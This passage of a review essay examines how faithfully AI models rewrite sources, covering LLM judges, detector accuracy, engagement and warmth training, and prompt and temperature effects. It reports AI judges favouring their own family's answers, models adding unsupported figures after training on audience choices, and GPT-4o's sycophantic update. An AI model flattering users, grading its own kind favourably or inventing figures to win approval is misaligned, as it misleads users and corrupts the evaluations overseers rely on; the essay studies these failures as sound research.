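Dutta and colleagues compared GPT-4o and several older measures with their students' ratings of podcast turns. The table gives each measure's correlation with those ratings, averaged over five fields.

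| Measure | Average correlation | Lowest and highest field |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.63 | 0.59 to 0.68 |
| Word precision | 0.43 | 0.24 to 0.54 |
| BERTScore (F1) | 0.28 | 0.02 to 0.53 |
| FaithCritic, a trained detector | 0.15 | 0.02 to 0.29 |
| Word recall | 0.14 | 0.10 to 0.19 |

Word recall is the share of the source's words that appear in the turn, and one turn can contain very little of a 50-page document. More surprisingly, word precision beat a program trained to detect unfaithful text. Hosts who go off topic probably use words that aren't in the document, so even a crude count detects some unfaithfulness.

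A correlation of 0.63 means that GPT-4o's grades account for only about 40% of the variation in the students' ratings (0.63² ≈ 0.40). It also doesn't show whether the grades are consistently too high or too low. The correlation would have been perfect even if GPT-4o had graded every turn exactly one point higher than the students did.

Some measures match human judgments partly by relying on surface features, such as the words a summary shares with its source. All six that Ramprasad and Wallace tested did worse on summaries where these features were a poor guide to accuracy. Adding sentences with no real content raised most of the measures' scores, sometimes by more than correcting an error did. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (2025) also found that rewording a summary could change its score even when the meaning stayed the same.

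In *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on 2,044 summary sentences that two graduate students had labelled. Their main measure, balanced accuracy, is the average of the share of unfaithful sentences a detector catches and the share of faithful ones it passes, so guessing would score 50%. The last column below is calculated from the paper's figures.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy | Caught, per 100 unfaithful sentences | Flagged in total, rightly or wrongly |
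|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.5% | 71 | 102 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.3% | 65 | 95 |
| MiniCheck 7B | 60.8% | 26 | 46 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 60.4% | 21 | 24 |
| LLM-Check (attention score) | 53.6% | 59 | 324 |

GPT-5's count of unfaithful sentences would be almost right, but only because its 31 false alarms nearly cancel out its 29 misses. DeepSeek-V3 is a good choice for avoiding false alarms, but its estimate would be less than a quarter of the true rate. Two studies of the same summaries could therefore publish rates that differ by a factor of four just because they used different detectors.

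GPT-5's result may overstate its ability. GPT-5 was one of five models whose disagreement with a label led the annotators to recheck it, so its answers may have influenced some of the final labels. The test also left out the sentences the annotators had found hardest to classify. Newer models may do better.

Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, tested older models as faithfulness checkers on four sets of labelled summaries. GPT-4o had the best average, 77.4%, when it judged whole summaries. It scored 73.0% when it checked claims one at a time, but the prompts also differed, so splitting the summaries into claims may not have caused the drop. HHEM-2.1-Open, the program that graded Vectara's earlier leaderboard, averaged 65.8% on whole summaries.

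A judge performed better when it was shown other summaries of the same article in which people had marked the errors. On the hardest set, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 84.0% with these examples and at most 68.8% without them. This method suits a leaderboard that reuses the same articles, but a newspaper checking a summary of today's story would have no such examples.

Sometimes the human labels are wrong. Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, reviewed cases in which GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with each other but not with the human label. Two reviewers sided with the models in 71% of these cases in one dataset and 87% in another. However, both were among the paper's authors and had read the models' explanations first, which may have swayed them.

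### Judges that prefer their own family's writing

Judges may also be biased towards text from their own developer's models. Because that text might deserve a higher score, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) used human ratings to account for quality in *Play Favorites*. Nine models answered almost 600 prompts and then graded all the answers. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers higher than the human ratings justified, and GPT and Claude models also favoured answers from other models in their families.

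The bias was about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Most average scores were between 0.9 and 1, so a bias of that size could change which model came first. For most models, the bias was smaller in summaries than in answers to open-ended questions. Llama 3 8B rated the faithfulness of its own answers lower than people did, so the bias doesn't always favour the model doing the judging.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) compared how four families of open models judged the same answers to general prompts, choosing between two at a time. No model judged its own answers, but judges tended to prefer answers from other models in their family. Qwen's answers won 62.0% of the available support from the Qwen judge but 54.4% from the other three, a gap of 7.6 percentage points. Across the four families, the gap ranged from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma. Judges found text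 from their own family easier to predict, which may explain much of the preference.

The order of the answers mattered even more. Swapping it changed the judges' choice of winner in 55% of pairs. Averaging the two orders removes this effect but turns every reversed verdict into a tie, which can hide real differences.

Hiding the models' names isn't enough to stop AI judges from favoring their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, and revealing which model wrote each answer slightly reduced the effect. Using several judges helps only if they come from different model families. Pastorino and Moosavi used a jury of three OpenAI models to detect framing, so a majority vote would not correct a preference that all three shared.

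### What an average hides

Even perfect grades can give a misleading average. Suppose a judge grades two podcasts of 20 turns each from 1 to 5.

| Podcast | Grades | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two fabricated turns | eighteen 5s, two 1s | 92 | 4.6 |
| Eight slightly loose turns | twelve 5s, eight 4s | 92 | 4.6 |

The first podcast might contain an invented quote and a false claim about side effects, while the second might contain only small inferences that the document nearly supports. A publisher should reject the first but could reasonably release the second. Reporting the lowest grade, or the number of turns graded 1 or 2, would distinguish the two.

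A low error rate per turn can mislead just as a low rate per sentence can. If 2% of turns are unsupported and the errors are independent, the chance that a podcast of 100 turns contains at least one is:

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

A company could therefore truthfully advertise that 98% of turns are faithful when 87% of its podcasts contain an unsupported one.

Real errors may not be independent. The hosts who went from discussing a volcanic feature to discussing life on Mars probably made several unsupported remarks in a row. If errors always came in blocks of five turns, only about 33% of the 100-turn podcasts would contain errors at the same 2% rate, but each of those would have at least five bad turns. A study should report both the share of turns and the share of podcasts with errors, because readers can't work out one from the other.

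### Why published rates are hard to compare

The figures in the table all describe how far rewrites or answers depart from their sources, but they measure such different things that ranking them would be meaningless.

| Study | Result | Unit | What counts | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vectara's newer leaderboard | 3.3% for the best model at launch | Summary | A score below 0.5 from Vectara's program | None |
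| Hagar and colleagues | 30% | Chat answer | At least one unsupported statement | None |
| Belem and colleagues, science as news | 44–75% | Sentence | Any change in certainty, however slight | Journalists, under different conditions |
| Peters and Chin-Yee, medical abstracts | 26–73 percentage points above the source | Summary | Any generalised conclusion | Experts, for full articles only |
| Dutta and colleagues | 3.89 out of 5 for the best model | Podcast turn | Average grade for support | None |

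The threshold for calling something an error can matter as much as the unit. Atasoy and colleagues describe two datasets of news summaries with different thresholds. In SummEval, a summary counts as faithful only if all three experts give it 5 out of 5. In QAGS-C, two of three experts must accept each sentence. If each expert wrongly marked down one sound text in ten, at random, requiring all three to agree would label 27% of sound texts unfaithful, while a majority vote would label 3% unfaithful.

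Researchers also have to decide how to count statements that are true but need outside knowledge. Ding and colleagues give the example of an article that says the golfer Jack Nicklaus collected his sixth green jacket. A summary says he won the Masters six times, which a golf fan would accept and others would have to look up. The annotators judged 6% of GPT-5's sentences unfaithful and put another 16% in doubtful categories, mostly because of outside knowledge. GPT-5's rate of unfaithful sentences is therefore 6% or 22%, depending on whether the doubtful ones count. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) warns that checking smaller units doesn't solve this, because researchers still have to decide whether they are measuring faithfulness or factual truth.

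For certainty, scope and sentiment, the direction of changes matters as well as their frequency. Suppose one model raises certainty in 20% of rewrites, while another raises it in 10% and lowers it in 10%. Both change certainty in 20% of rewrites, but only the first would consistently make research sound more settled.

Longer summaries tend to have higher error rates per summary, but adding sentences copied from the source can lower the error rate per claim without removing any errors. A fair comparison needs summaries of similar length or an analysis that adjusts for length.

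Finally, an AI system's error rate means little unless we also know how often people make the same errors. Even that comparison is rough unless the same judge assesses both sets of texts using the same rules. Differences in judges and rules are probably one reason why estimates of how often human writers change the certainty of a claim vary so much.

### When people disagree

Researchers usually check automatic scores against human judgments, so it matters how well the human judges agree. Low agreement can have two different causes.

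One reason agreement between annotators can be low after correcting for chance is that faults are rare. In Spiliopoulou and colleagues' study, all three annotators gave the same faithfulness rating in 83% of cases, yet Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance, was only 0.15. Suppose two annotators each pass 95% of summaries. If they chose at random, they would still agree 90.5% of the time (0.95² + 0.05²). If they actually agreed 92% of the time, they would be only about 16% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. They might agree on nearly every summary but seldom on which few are faulty, and a detector needs to find those few.

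The other cause is that people read the same words differently. This probably explains much of the weak agreement about certainty in Belem and colleagues' study. They compared their judge with the annotators' average, which can hide disagreement. If five readers think a rewrite sounds more certain and five think it sounds less certain, the average is the same as if all ten saw no difference.

This limit would remain even with a better judge, because a pair that divides readers has no agreed answer. More annotators would make the average more stable but wouldn't make the readers agree. A finding that a model raised certainty in half of its rewrites therefore means that readers of those rewrites would come away more confident on average, though not necessarily every reader would.

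Framing has the same problem. Pastorino and Moosavi's experts settled doubtful cases by discussion, so the jury's fairly good agreement with them shows how well it matched one agreed reading. Someone who opposed closing the Mill Road library might find "axed" accurate, while a councillor who voted for the closure might call it slanted. Reporting that six in ten readers noticed a slant would be more informative than labelling the summary "framed".

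## Whether training for engagement costs fidelity

When companies train models to please an audience, the models may become less faithful to their sources, because some departures from a source make a text more appealing. "Drug X helps people with asthma" is snappier than a sentence reporting an association in 84 adults over eight weeks, and a host who calls a result amazing may hold attention better than one who reads out a confidence interval. There is good evidence for parts of this argument, but the most direct experiment gave mixed results, and it used small models and a simulated audience.

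### Engagement, approval and comprehension

Engagement is any audience response that a developer uses as a target, such as clicks, time spent, continued listening or votes for one answer over another. Approval is engagement in which people give a verdict, such as a vote or a thumbs-up. Comprehension is what people understand afterwards, which clicks and votes don't measure directly.

Suppose three people listen to a podcast about the asthma study. The first keeps listening because the hosts promise a breakthrough, then gives it a thumbs-down because there wasn't one. The second enjoys it, gives it a thumbs-up and wrongly believes that drug X works for children. The third finds it dull and stops after two minutes, but correctly remembers that the drug may help some adults with mild asthma. A developer who measured listening time and ratings would get the worst score from the third listener,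 the only one who understood the study.

### The argument in four premises

The claim that training for engagement makes rewrites less faithful depends on four premises:

1. Audiences prefer confident, vivid text.
2. Training a model on their choices makes it write more of that text.
3. The change makes its rewrites less faithful.
4. Companies train the products people use in this way.

The argument fails if any of these is false. The underlying worry could still be justified, though, because a company could prompt a model to write the same kind of text.

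### Do people prefer confident answers?

To train a chatbot on human preferences, developers typically show people pairs of answers and ask which is better. They use the choices to train a reward model, a program that predicts which answers people will like. The reward model then scores the chatbot's answers during further training, and the chatbot learns to give more answers like those that score well. If people tend to reject hedged answers, the chatbot can learn to avoid hedging.

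Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, found signs of this in four collections of comparisons that developers had used to train a public reward model. Expressions of doubt appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the preferred ones. But boosters such as "I'm 100% certain" were also slightly more common in the rejected texts (2.95% against 2.72%). The same pattern was starker in the reward model's scores on questions about capital cities, which averaged 4.03 for plain answers, 0.82 for answers with boosters and −1.86 for hedged answers.

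A preference for plain statements is enough to make a rewrite less faithful, because deleting a hedge leaves a plain statement. In another of the team's experiments, people relied on plain answers nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on answers with boosters. A summary can therefore sound sure just by dropping the word "may", without saying that a study "proves" something.

Newer reward models have the same bias. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five, including the one Zhou and colleagues had examined, by putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of answers to questions on mathematics, reasoning and general knowledge. All five scored wrong answers higher without the hedge, even though it would have warned a reader. Hedging the correct answer reduced the models' accuracy in choosing it over wrong ones by an average of 22.6%. The researchers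 reduced the bias by removing the part of each model's internal calculations that tracked hedging, so training on preferences doesn't have to penalise doubt this much.

Real votes show a weaker dislike of hedging. Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, analysed 115,396 comparisons from 2024 and 2025 on Arena, a website where people ask a question and choose between two anonymous models' answers. They estimated the effect of each feature of an answer while holding the others fixed, including its accuracy as graded by a language model. Tentative wording cost an answer 0.10 logits, a unit that converts to a chance of winning:

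1 ÷ (1 + e^0.10) ≈ 0.475

A hedged answer would therefore win about 47.5% of the time against the same answer without hedging, though the estimates imply that about 37% of users prefer tentative wording. Accuracy mattered much more. An answer scored 7 out of 10 for accuracy would win 73% of the time against one scored 3.

The votes only partly support the idea that people prefer vivid text. Longer answers and answers with tables did better, but a positive tone made almost no difference. In *DSArena* (2026), which compared AI-written data analyses, people favoured visually richer reports more often than AI judges did, while the judges gave more credit for formal checks and statistical support. Neither study suggests that people prefer hype.

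Arena voters choose their own questions and sometimes know the answer, so they may also be better able to reward accuracy than people who ask for a summary. Someone who hasn't read the source can't tell an invented quotation from a real one, and may vote for whichever summary reads better.

AI judges, by contrast, can favor hedging. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined a widely used set of answers about images, rated by OpenAI's GPT-4V. Among pairs of similar length, the preferred answers contained 1.48 times as many hedges as the rejected ones. A model trained on those ratings could learn to hedge more.

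The kind of hedge may matter too. "I'm not entirely sure" expresses the model's own doubt, while "appears to be" describes the image. A faithful summary has to preserve its source's doubt, as in "the authors say it may help some patients". A reward model could give that sentence a high score and still penalise "I'm not sure, but I think drug X helps". None of these studies tested whether people or reward models penalise a summary for keeping its source's hedges.

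### Training on an audience's choices

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested what happens when models learn from an audience while rewriting real sources. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, wrote sales pitches from Amazon descriptions of electronics, campaign speeches from biographies of congressional candidates, and social media posts from CNN and *Daily Mail* articles. Each task had 1,024 sources for training and another 1,024 for testing.

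For each training source, the model wrote two versions. An audience of 20 personas, all played by GPT-4o mini, commented on both and chose one. Many of the personas were unlike typical shoppers or voters. The two examples in the paper are Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and the washed-up actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*.

El and Zou then trained the models in two ways. In rejection fine-tuning, a model learned to imitate the version that most of the audience had chosen, along with the reasoning it had written beforehand. In text feedback, it also learned to predict the audience's comments, which might teach it why a version had won. Training reduces a quantity called the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts a text, and text feedback adds two losses together:

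total loss = loss on the winning version + loss on the audience's comments

The prompts all included an instruction to be faithful. The social media prompt, for example, was to write a post "aimed at getting the most likes, while staying faithful to the facts".

Both methods generally made the models more popular with the simulated audience. The table shows each trained model's win rate against its untrained version, in percentage points above 50%.

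| Model and training | Sales | Elections | Social media |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, choices only | +0.08 | +2.41 | +5.44 |
| Qwen, choices and comments | +0.52 | +3.04 | +7.51 |
| Llama, choices only | +6.26 | +4.16 | +2.82 |
| Llama, choices and comments | +5.93 | +4.87 | +2.43 |

GPT-4o then checked the test texts for five faults. Each figure below is the share of texts with the fault, followed in brackets by the relative change from the untrained model.

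| Fault | Model | Untrained | Choices only | Choices and comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% (+57%) | 1.27% (+40%) |
| | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% (+6%) | 2.60% (+14%) |
| Elections: "disinformation" | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% (+22%) | 7.23% (+27%) |
| | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% (+26%) | 6.41% (+26%) |
| Elections: populist language | Qwen | 26.69% | 30.01% (+12%) | 29.87% (+12%) |
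| | Llama | 23.02% | 24.45% (+6%) | 24.97% (+8%) |
| Social media: "disinformation" | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% (+139%) | 4.79% (+189%) |
| | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% (−15%) | 5.53% (−29%) |
| Social media: unsafe encouragement | Qwen | 1.60% | 1.69% (+6%) | 1.86% (+16%) |
| | Llama | 0.98% | 1.24% (+26%) | 1.37% (+40%) |

The paper's most striking result is that disinformation in Qwen's social media posts rose 188.6% after training, from 1.66% to 4.79%, or from about 17 to 49 of the 1,024 posts. The benefit was that the trained Qwen won 57.5% of its contests with the untrained version. One article reported that a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, had killed at least 78 people, but a post by a model trained with text feedback gave the number as 80.

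Llama's posts also became more popular, but its disinformation rate fell from 7.78% to 5.53%. Qwen's rate almost tripled but was still lower than Llama's, so a company worried about invented figures might have gained more from choosing Qwen over Llama than from avoiding this kind of training.

In sales, Qwen's misrepresentation rate rose by 40–57%, but it won almost no extra customers. The increase was only four or five more pitches with misrepresentations out of 1,024.

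If each text counts as an independent sample, Qwen's increase on social media is too large to be chance, Llama's decrease is borderline, and any one of the other changes could be chance. Those other changes were all increases, though, which makes chance a less likely explanation for the whole set. El and Zou repeated only GPT-4o's grading, so their repeated runs don't show how much the results would vary if the models were trained again.

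The paper's abstract also pairs some figures that come from different experiments. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. In the detailed results, the sales gain came from Llama trained only on choices, while the 14.0% came from Llama trained on both choices and comments. For elections, the abstract pairs Llama's 4.9% gain in votes with increases in disinformation and populist language from Qwen, which gained only 2.4 points in that run. The social media figures do come from a single model trained in one way.

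### A different simulated audience

El and Zou repeated the experiments with an audience defined only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city or the countryside. The trained models again won more often, but the effect on faithfulness was weaker. Disinformation in campaign speeches didn't change on average. Disinformation in Qwen's social media posts fell by 12% after training on choices alone and rose by 77% after training with text feedback.

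The untrained models' rates differed between the two sets of experiments, even though these models had not yet learned from either audience. Qwen's social media rate was 1.66% in the first set and 2.70% in the second, and Llama's was 7.78% and 5.86%. The models presumably wrote new posts each time. Llama's apparent improvement may therefore be due in large part to an unusually bad set of posts before training, since its rate with text feedback was about the same in both sets (5.53% and 5.66%). Qwen's rate with text feedback was 4.79% in both, an increase of 189% from the first starting rate and 77% from the second.

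### What the faults measure

In these tests, "disinformation" meant only numbers, statistics or other quantitative claims that GPT-4o judged the source didn't explicitly contain. That is a reasonable test for one kind of unsupported addition, but it would count a harmless calculation, such as a candidate's age worked out from a date of birth. It would also miss an invented motive, a deleted "may" or a claim about some people with asthma widened to everyone who has it.

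The sales test checked whether a pitch recommended, justified or minimised conduct that US consumer law would treat as unfair or deceptive. It did catch some additions, such as a pitch for a watch case that described "soft and flexible silicone material" when the product description didn't mention silicone. The tests for populist language and unsafe encouragement don't measure faithfulness, because a faithful speech based on a populist biography may well be populist.

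None of the five tests measured how confident or vivid the texts were. The rise in populist language suggests that the speeches became more emotional, but the experiment doesn't show whether the models learned to drop hedges.

Invented numbers can't explain most of Qwen's extra popularity. After training, about three more posts per 100 contained them. Even if each of those posts went from a 50% chance of winning to a certain win, Qwen's share of wins would rise by only about 1.6 percentage points, and it actually rose by 7.5. The rest of the gain may have come partly from harmless changes, such as a better opening line, and partly from kinds of unfaithfulness that nobody counted.

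El and Zou also tested whether the gains carried over to people. They showed 38 participants pairs of sales pitches for 49 products, one by the original Llama and one by the version trained with text feedback. Participants chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), close to the simulated result. This is good evidence that a model can learn from simulated customers how to persuade real ones. It doesn't show that people prefer unfaithful pitches, because El and Zou didn't ask participants about accuracy and only 2.6% of the trained model's pitches contained a misrepresentation.

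Fradkin and colleagues' results also suggest that a model can please people without becoming less accurate. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro short instructions based on simulated users' tastes, such as a preference for tables or concise answers. They estimate that users would choose the adapted answer 68% of the time. Nearly all the gain came from links, emoji, tables and length, and changes in accuracy contributed little. However, a link raises the estimate whether or not it works, and a summary with broken links would look better sourced than it is.

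### Training for warmth and approval

A friendlier style can affect accuracy even when nobody trains a model on an audience's choices. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models, including GPT-4o, on warmer versions of real chatbot replies. The training set had 3,667 pairs of messages and replies, according to the preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025). The warmer replies were meant to keep the content of the originals while adding empathy and informal language.

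The warm models made more mistakes than the original models on questions about trivia, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, and the warm models' rates were 7.43 percentage points higher on average. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and to 11 points when the user stated a false belief. The abstract reports an increase of 10 to 30 points, well above the average for ordinary questions.

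Most of the warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so they hadn't simply become less capable. Their replies were shorter, but allowing for length reduced the effect only slightly, to 6.99 points. Three models trained on cold, direct versions of the same replies did about as well as the originals or better, ranging from 3 points more errors to 13 points fewer. The cold and warm replies may have differed in other ways too, but the comparison suggests that the warmth, not the extra training, caused the additional errors.

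This is strong evidence that training a model's tone can change its content. But the models answered questions from memory, without a source to rewrite. A model that agrees with a sad user that the Earth is flat might still summarise an astronomy article correctly, since the article supplies the facts and the user hasn't asked for agreement. The risk may be higher when people upload their own work and hope for praise, but the study didn't test this. It also trained models to imitate warm replies rather than to win votes or hold attention.

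OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o is a closer example of training for approval. It made the model excessively flattering and agreeable, a fault known as sycophancy. OpenAI withdrew the update after three days, according to The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update*. The company explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI as saying that the changes had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

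The episode shows that feedback from real users can contribute to a serious fault in a widely used product, but it wasn't a controlled experiment. The same update changed how the model used memory and recent information, and OpenAI thought several changes might have combined to cause the problem. The fault was that the model was overly supportive of its users, which might lead a chatbot to praise a bad business plan, for example. OpenAI's account doesn't say whether the model's summaries of documents also became less faithful.

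### What companies disclose

The rollback led OpenAI to explain how it uses engagement. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says the company trains its models with signals such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI also tests a model on a small number of users before releasing it, and looks at their ratings, choices between pairs of answers, and "usage patterns".

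Ratings that go into a reward signal directly change what the model learns, while usage figures from a trial can influence which model the company releases without being part of its training. But if a company repeatedly chose the version that people used most, the result could be similar. OpenAI's statements don't specify which usage patterns it looks at or how much they count in its decisions.

The sycophancy case also shows why trials of this kind may not catch such faults. A trial that measures whether people like an answer will probably miss a fault that makes the answer more appealing. The Decoder reports that neither OpenAI's usual tests nor its small user trials revealed the problem. Some expert testers had concerns about the model's style, but the company launched the update because the other results were good.

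OpenAI responded by promising to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with flattery, which users may tire of. It would help less with summaries that overstate their source, because a person who never reads the source may stay satisfied with them for years.

There is less evidence about podcasts. Johnson, describing NotebookLM, attributes the hosts' casual style to prompts and a separate editing step, and doesn't mention training on how long people listen. Ibrahim and colleagues quote OpenAI as wanting its models to be "empathetic" and "engaging", and note in their preprint that companies' exact training practices are opaque. Fradkin and colleagues expect services that depend on advertising to weigh the cost of running models against engagement and revenue. That gives companies a motive to train for engagement, but it isn't evidence that a particular product's summaries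 result from such training.

El and Zou's experiment also differs from OpenAI's training in that its models learned only from the audience, with no separate reward for accuracy, whereas OpenAI says it combined user ratings with other signals. A company that balances these signals well might avoid the faults, though OpenAI got the balance wrong in its April update.

### Confident rewrites without engagement training

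A prompt can have a similar effect to training for engagement, so a confident summary isn't evidence that a company trained its model that way. Belem and colleagues found that the same models changed the certainty of scientific findings more often when asked for a news story instead of a paraphrase. In El and Zou's tests, Llama put unsupported numbers in 7.78% of its posts when the prompt asked for likes, even before it was trained for engagement. Ibrahim and colleagues found that a prompt asking for warmth increased errors, but less, and less consistently, than training for warmth did.

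Models also learn habits of expression before anyone trains them on preferences. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) points out that expressions of certainty vary by subject in the text models first learn from, and that the example conversations used in later training contain biases too. When Cerda-Mardini and colleagues asked models to put probabilities into words, changing the topic, such as from cancer to restaurant recommendations, could affect how well the phrases matched the numbers.

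Some evidence suggests that preference training adds to these habits. Zhou and colleagues compared three versions of GPT-3. The original and the one fine-tuned on instructions used more hedges than boosters, while the one trained with human feedback used more boosters. The versions may have differed in other ways, and all three are very old.

To separate the causes, researchers could take one current model and train one copy on listeners' choices, one on accuracy and one on both. The original model and the copies would make podcasts from the same documents with the same prompt, and judges who didn't know which model had made each podcast would check for all five kinds of fault. If the copy trained on listeners' choices did worse than the original, that training would be the cause. If they did equally badly, it would be better to start by changing the prompt.

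### Do engaging formats teach more?

Even if an engaging format is less accurate, it could still leave people better informed. A doctor who listens to a podcast about a trial on the way to work may learn more than one who saves the paper and never opens it. Whether the format helps depends on what people would have done without it, but in most studies, everyone in the comparison group has to read the paper.

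There is little evidence so far. In Hanson and colleagues' study, trainee doctors scored slightly higher on quizzes after using NotebookLM than after reading, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Podcasts Versus Traditional Reading for Learning From Medical Articles*, Stadler, Richters and colleagues (2025) cite earlier research in which AI podcasts taught people at least as well as reading in certain contexts, but they warn that a short conversation may leave out important details and lead to shallower learning.

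Their own trial should provide a better test. Under the published plan, which contains no results, 60 doctors in Munich would each read one cardiology article and listen to a 15-minute NotebookLM podcast about another. One article is a case report about a patient with a rare heart inflammation, and the other is a technical paper on measuring a leaking heart valve. Half would hear the podcast about the case report and half the one about the technical paper. After each article or podcast, they would answer ten multiple-choice questions and rate their motivation, mental effort and sense of having learned.

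Stadler and colleagues are right to measure motivation and knowledge separately, because a podcast could improve one without the other. They expect reading to have a larger advantage for the technical paper, where a short conversation is more likely to omit something on the quiz. But their trial is designed to detect moderate differences, so it could miss a small gain or loss.

The trial may also provide little evidence about the harm unfaithful podcasts do. The researchers checked the transcripts for inaccuracies beforehand, which is the right way to treat doctors but means the podcasts may be more reliable than the ones people make for themselves. The trial's quiz, like the one in Hanson and colleagues' study, could miss false beliefs that doctors picked up from the hosts.

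A quiz could test for this by including claims that the source doesn't support. For the asthma study, the questions might be whether the researchers tested drug X on children, whether they compared it with existing drugs and whether the benefits lasted a year, with "not stated in the study" as one of the choices. Someone who enjoyed the podcast might remember more about the drug than someone who read the paper, but also be more likely to answer yes to all three.

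## Methods for keeping a rewrite close to its source

A user who wants a more faithful rewrite can change the prompt or, in some tools, the model's settings. A developer can train the model differently or add a program that catches errors, and a publisher can have someone check the result. Each remedy has a drawback, and most deal with only one or two of the five faults.

### Asking the model to be careful

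Belem and colleagues added "Preserve semantics of the original text" to their prompts for rewriting scientific findings, then "Do not hallucinate", and finally "Preserve the degree of certainty in the original text". With all three instructions, the share of paraphrases that changed the source's certainty fell from 50.6% to 40.1%, averaged over five models. In news rewrites, it fell from 64.3% to 41.9%.

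Most of this improvement came from the general instructions. They had brought the rate for news down to about 47%, but those rewrites still raised certainty nearly twice as often as they lowered it. The instruction about certainty mainly brought the numbers of increases and decreases closer together. In paraphrases, the three instructions together cut increases from 26.7% to 19.4%, but decreases only from 23.9% to 20.7%. The models no longer made science sound more certain on average, but about two in five rewrites still sounded too certain or too cautious.

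The paraphrase prompt's ban on copying phrases may have hurt the models' performance. Telling the model to keep words like "may" and "suggests" unchanged might work better, though the researchers didn't test this. They propose showing the model examples of good rewrites, or having a second program reject versions that change how certain the claims are.

Asking a model for accuracy can even make its summaries less accurate. Peters and Chin-Yee compared a simple request for a summary with two longer prompts. One told the model to "take a deep breath and work on this problem step by step", and the other told it not to introduce any inaccuracies. The table shows how many of each model's 100 summaries of medical abstracts had a generalised conclusion. Of the abstracts themselves, 20 had one.

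| Model | Simple request | Step by step | No inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |

Across these six models, the warning against inaccuracies raised the share of generalised summaries from 53% to 64%. The researchers report an odds ratio of 1.90 (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26) and describe generalised summaries as about twice as likely with the warning, but their share rose by about a fifth. The warning helped only Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

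Peters and Chin-Yee compare the effect to "ironic rebound", in which people who try not to think of a pink elephant think of one, but they haven't tested whether anything similar happens in models. Part of the problem may be that the prompt warned about inaccuracy without mentioning scope. If a study covered 84 adults with mild asthma, "Drug X helps people with asthma" is too broad but may not count as inaccurate, so the warning wouldn't necessarily prevent it. That could explain why the warning didn't help, but not why it made most models worse.

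They also suggest developers could add a hidden instruction to report results in the past tense. Tense makes little difference to lay readers, so an instruction to state who took part and for how long would probably help them more.

### The conflict over temperature

Peters and Chin-Yee recommend setting a model's temperature to 0 for important summaries, while Belem and colleagues found that this made changes in certainty more common. Temperature controls how much chance affects the choice of each token. A model gives every possible next token a score, z, and its probability of choosing that token is proportional to:

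e^(z ÷ temperature)

Lowering the temperature makes the model more likely to pick the most probable tokens. The formula doesn't work at a temperature of 0, so the model instead picks the most probable token every time, which is called greedy decoding.

Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower at temperature 0 than at 0.7. If half the summaries at 0.7 had generalised conclusions, about 19% would have them at 0. By contrast, Belem and colleagues found that certainty distortion was 9–20% higher at temperature 0 than at 1, depending on the model, mostly because more rewrites sounded surer than the source. The studies differ in several ways that could explain the conflict.

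| | Peters and Chin-Yee | Belem and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | Conclusions broader than the source's | Certainty raised or lowered |
| Task | Summarising abstracts | Paraphrasing single sentences or rewriting them as news |
| Temperatures | 0 and 0.7 | 0 and 1, with the least likely tokens excluded at 1 |
| Dates of tests | 2024 and 2025 | 2026 |

Both results could be right. Suppose the source says "may", and a model gives "will" a 60% probability and "may" 40%. At temperature 1, it keeps the hedge in four rewrites out of ten, but at temperature 0 it never does. If the probabilities were reversed, it would always keep the hedge at 0. Greedy decoding (temperature 0) always picks the most probable word, even when the margin is small, so it helps when that word matches the source and does harm when it doesn't.

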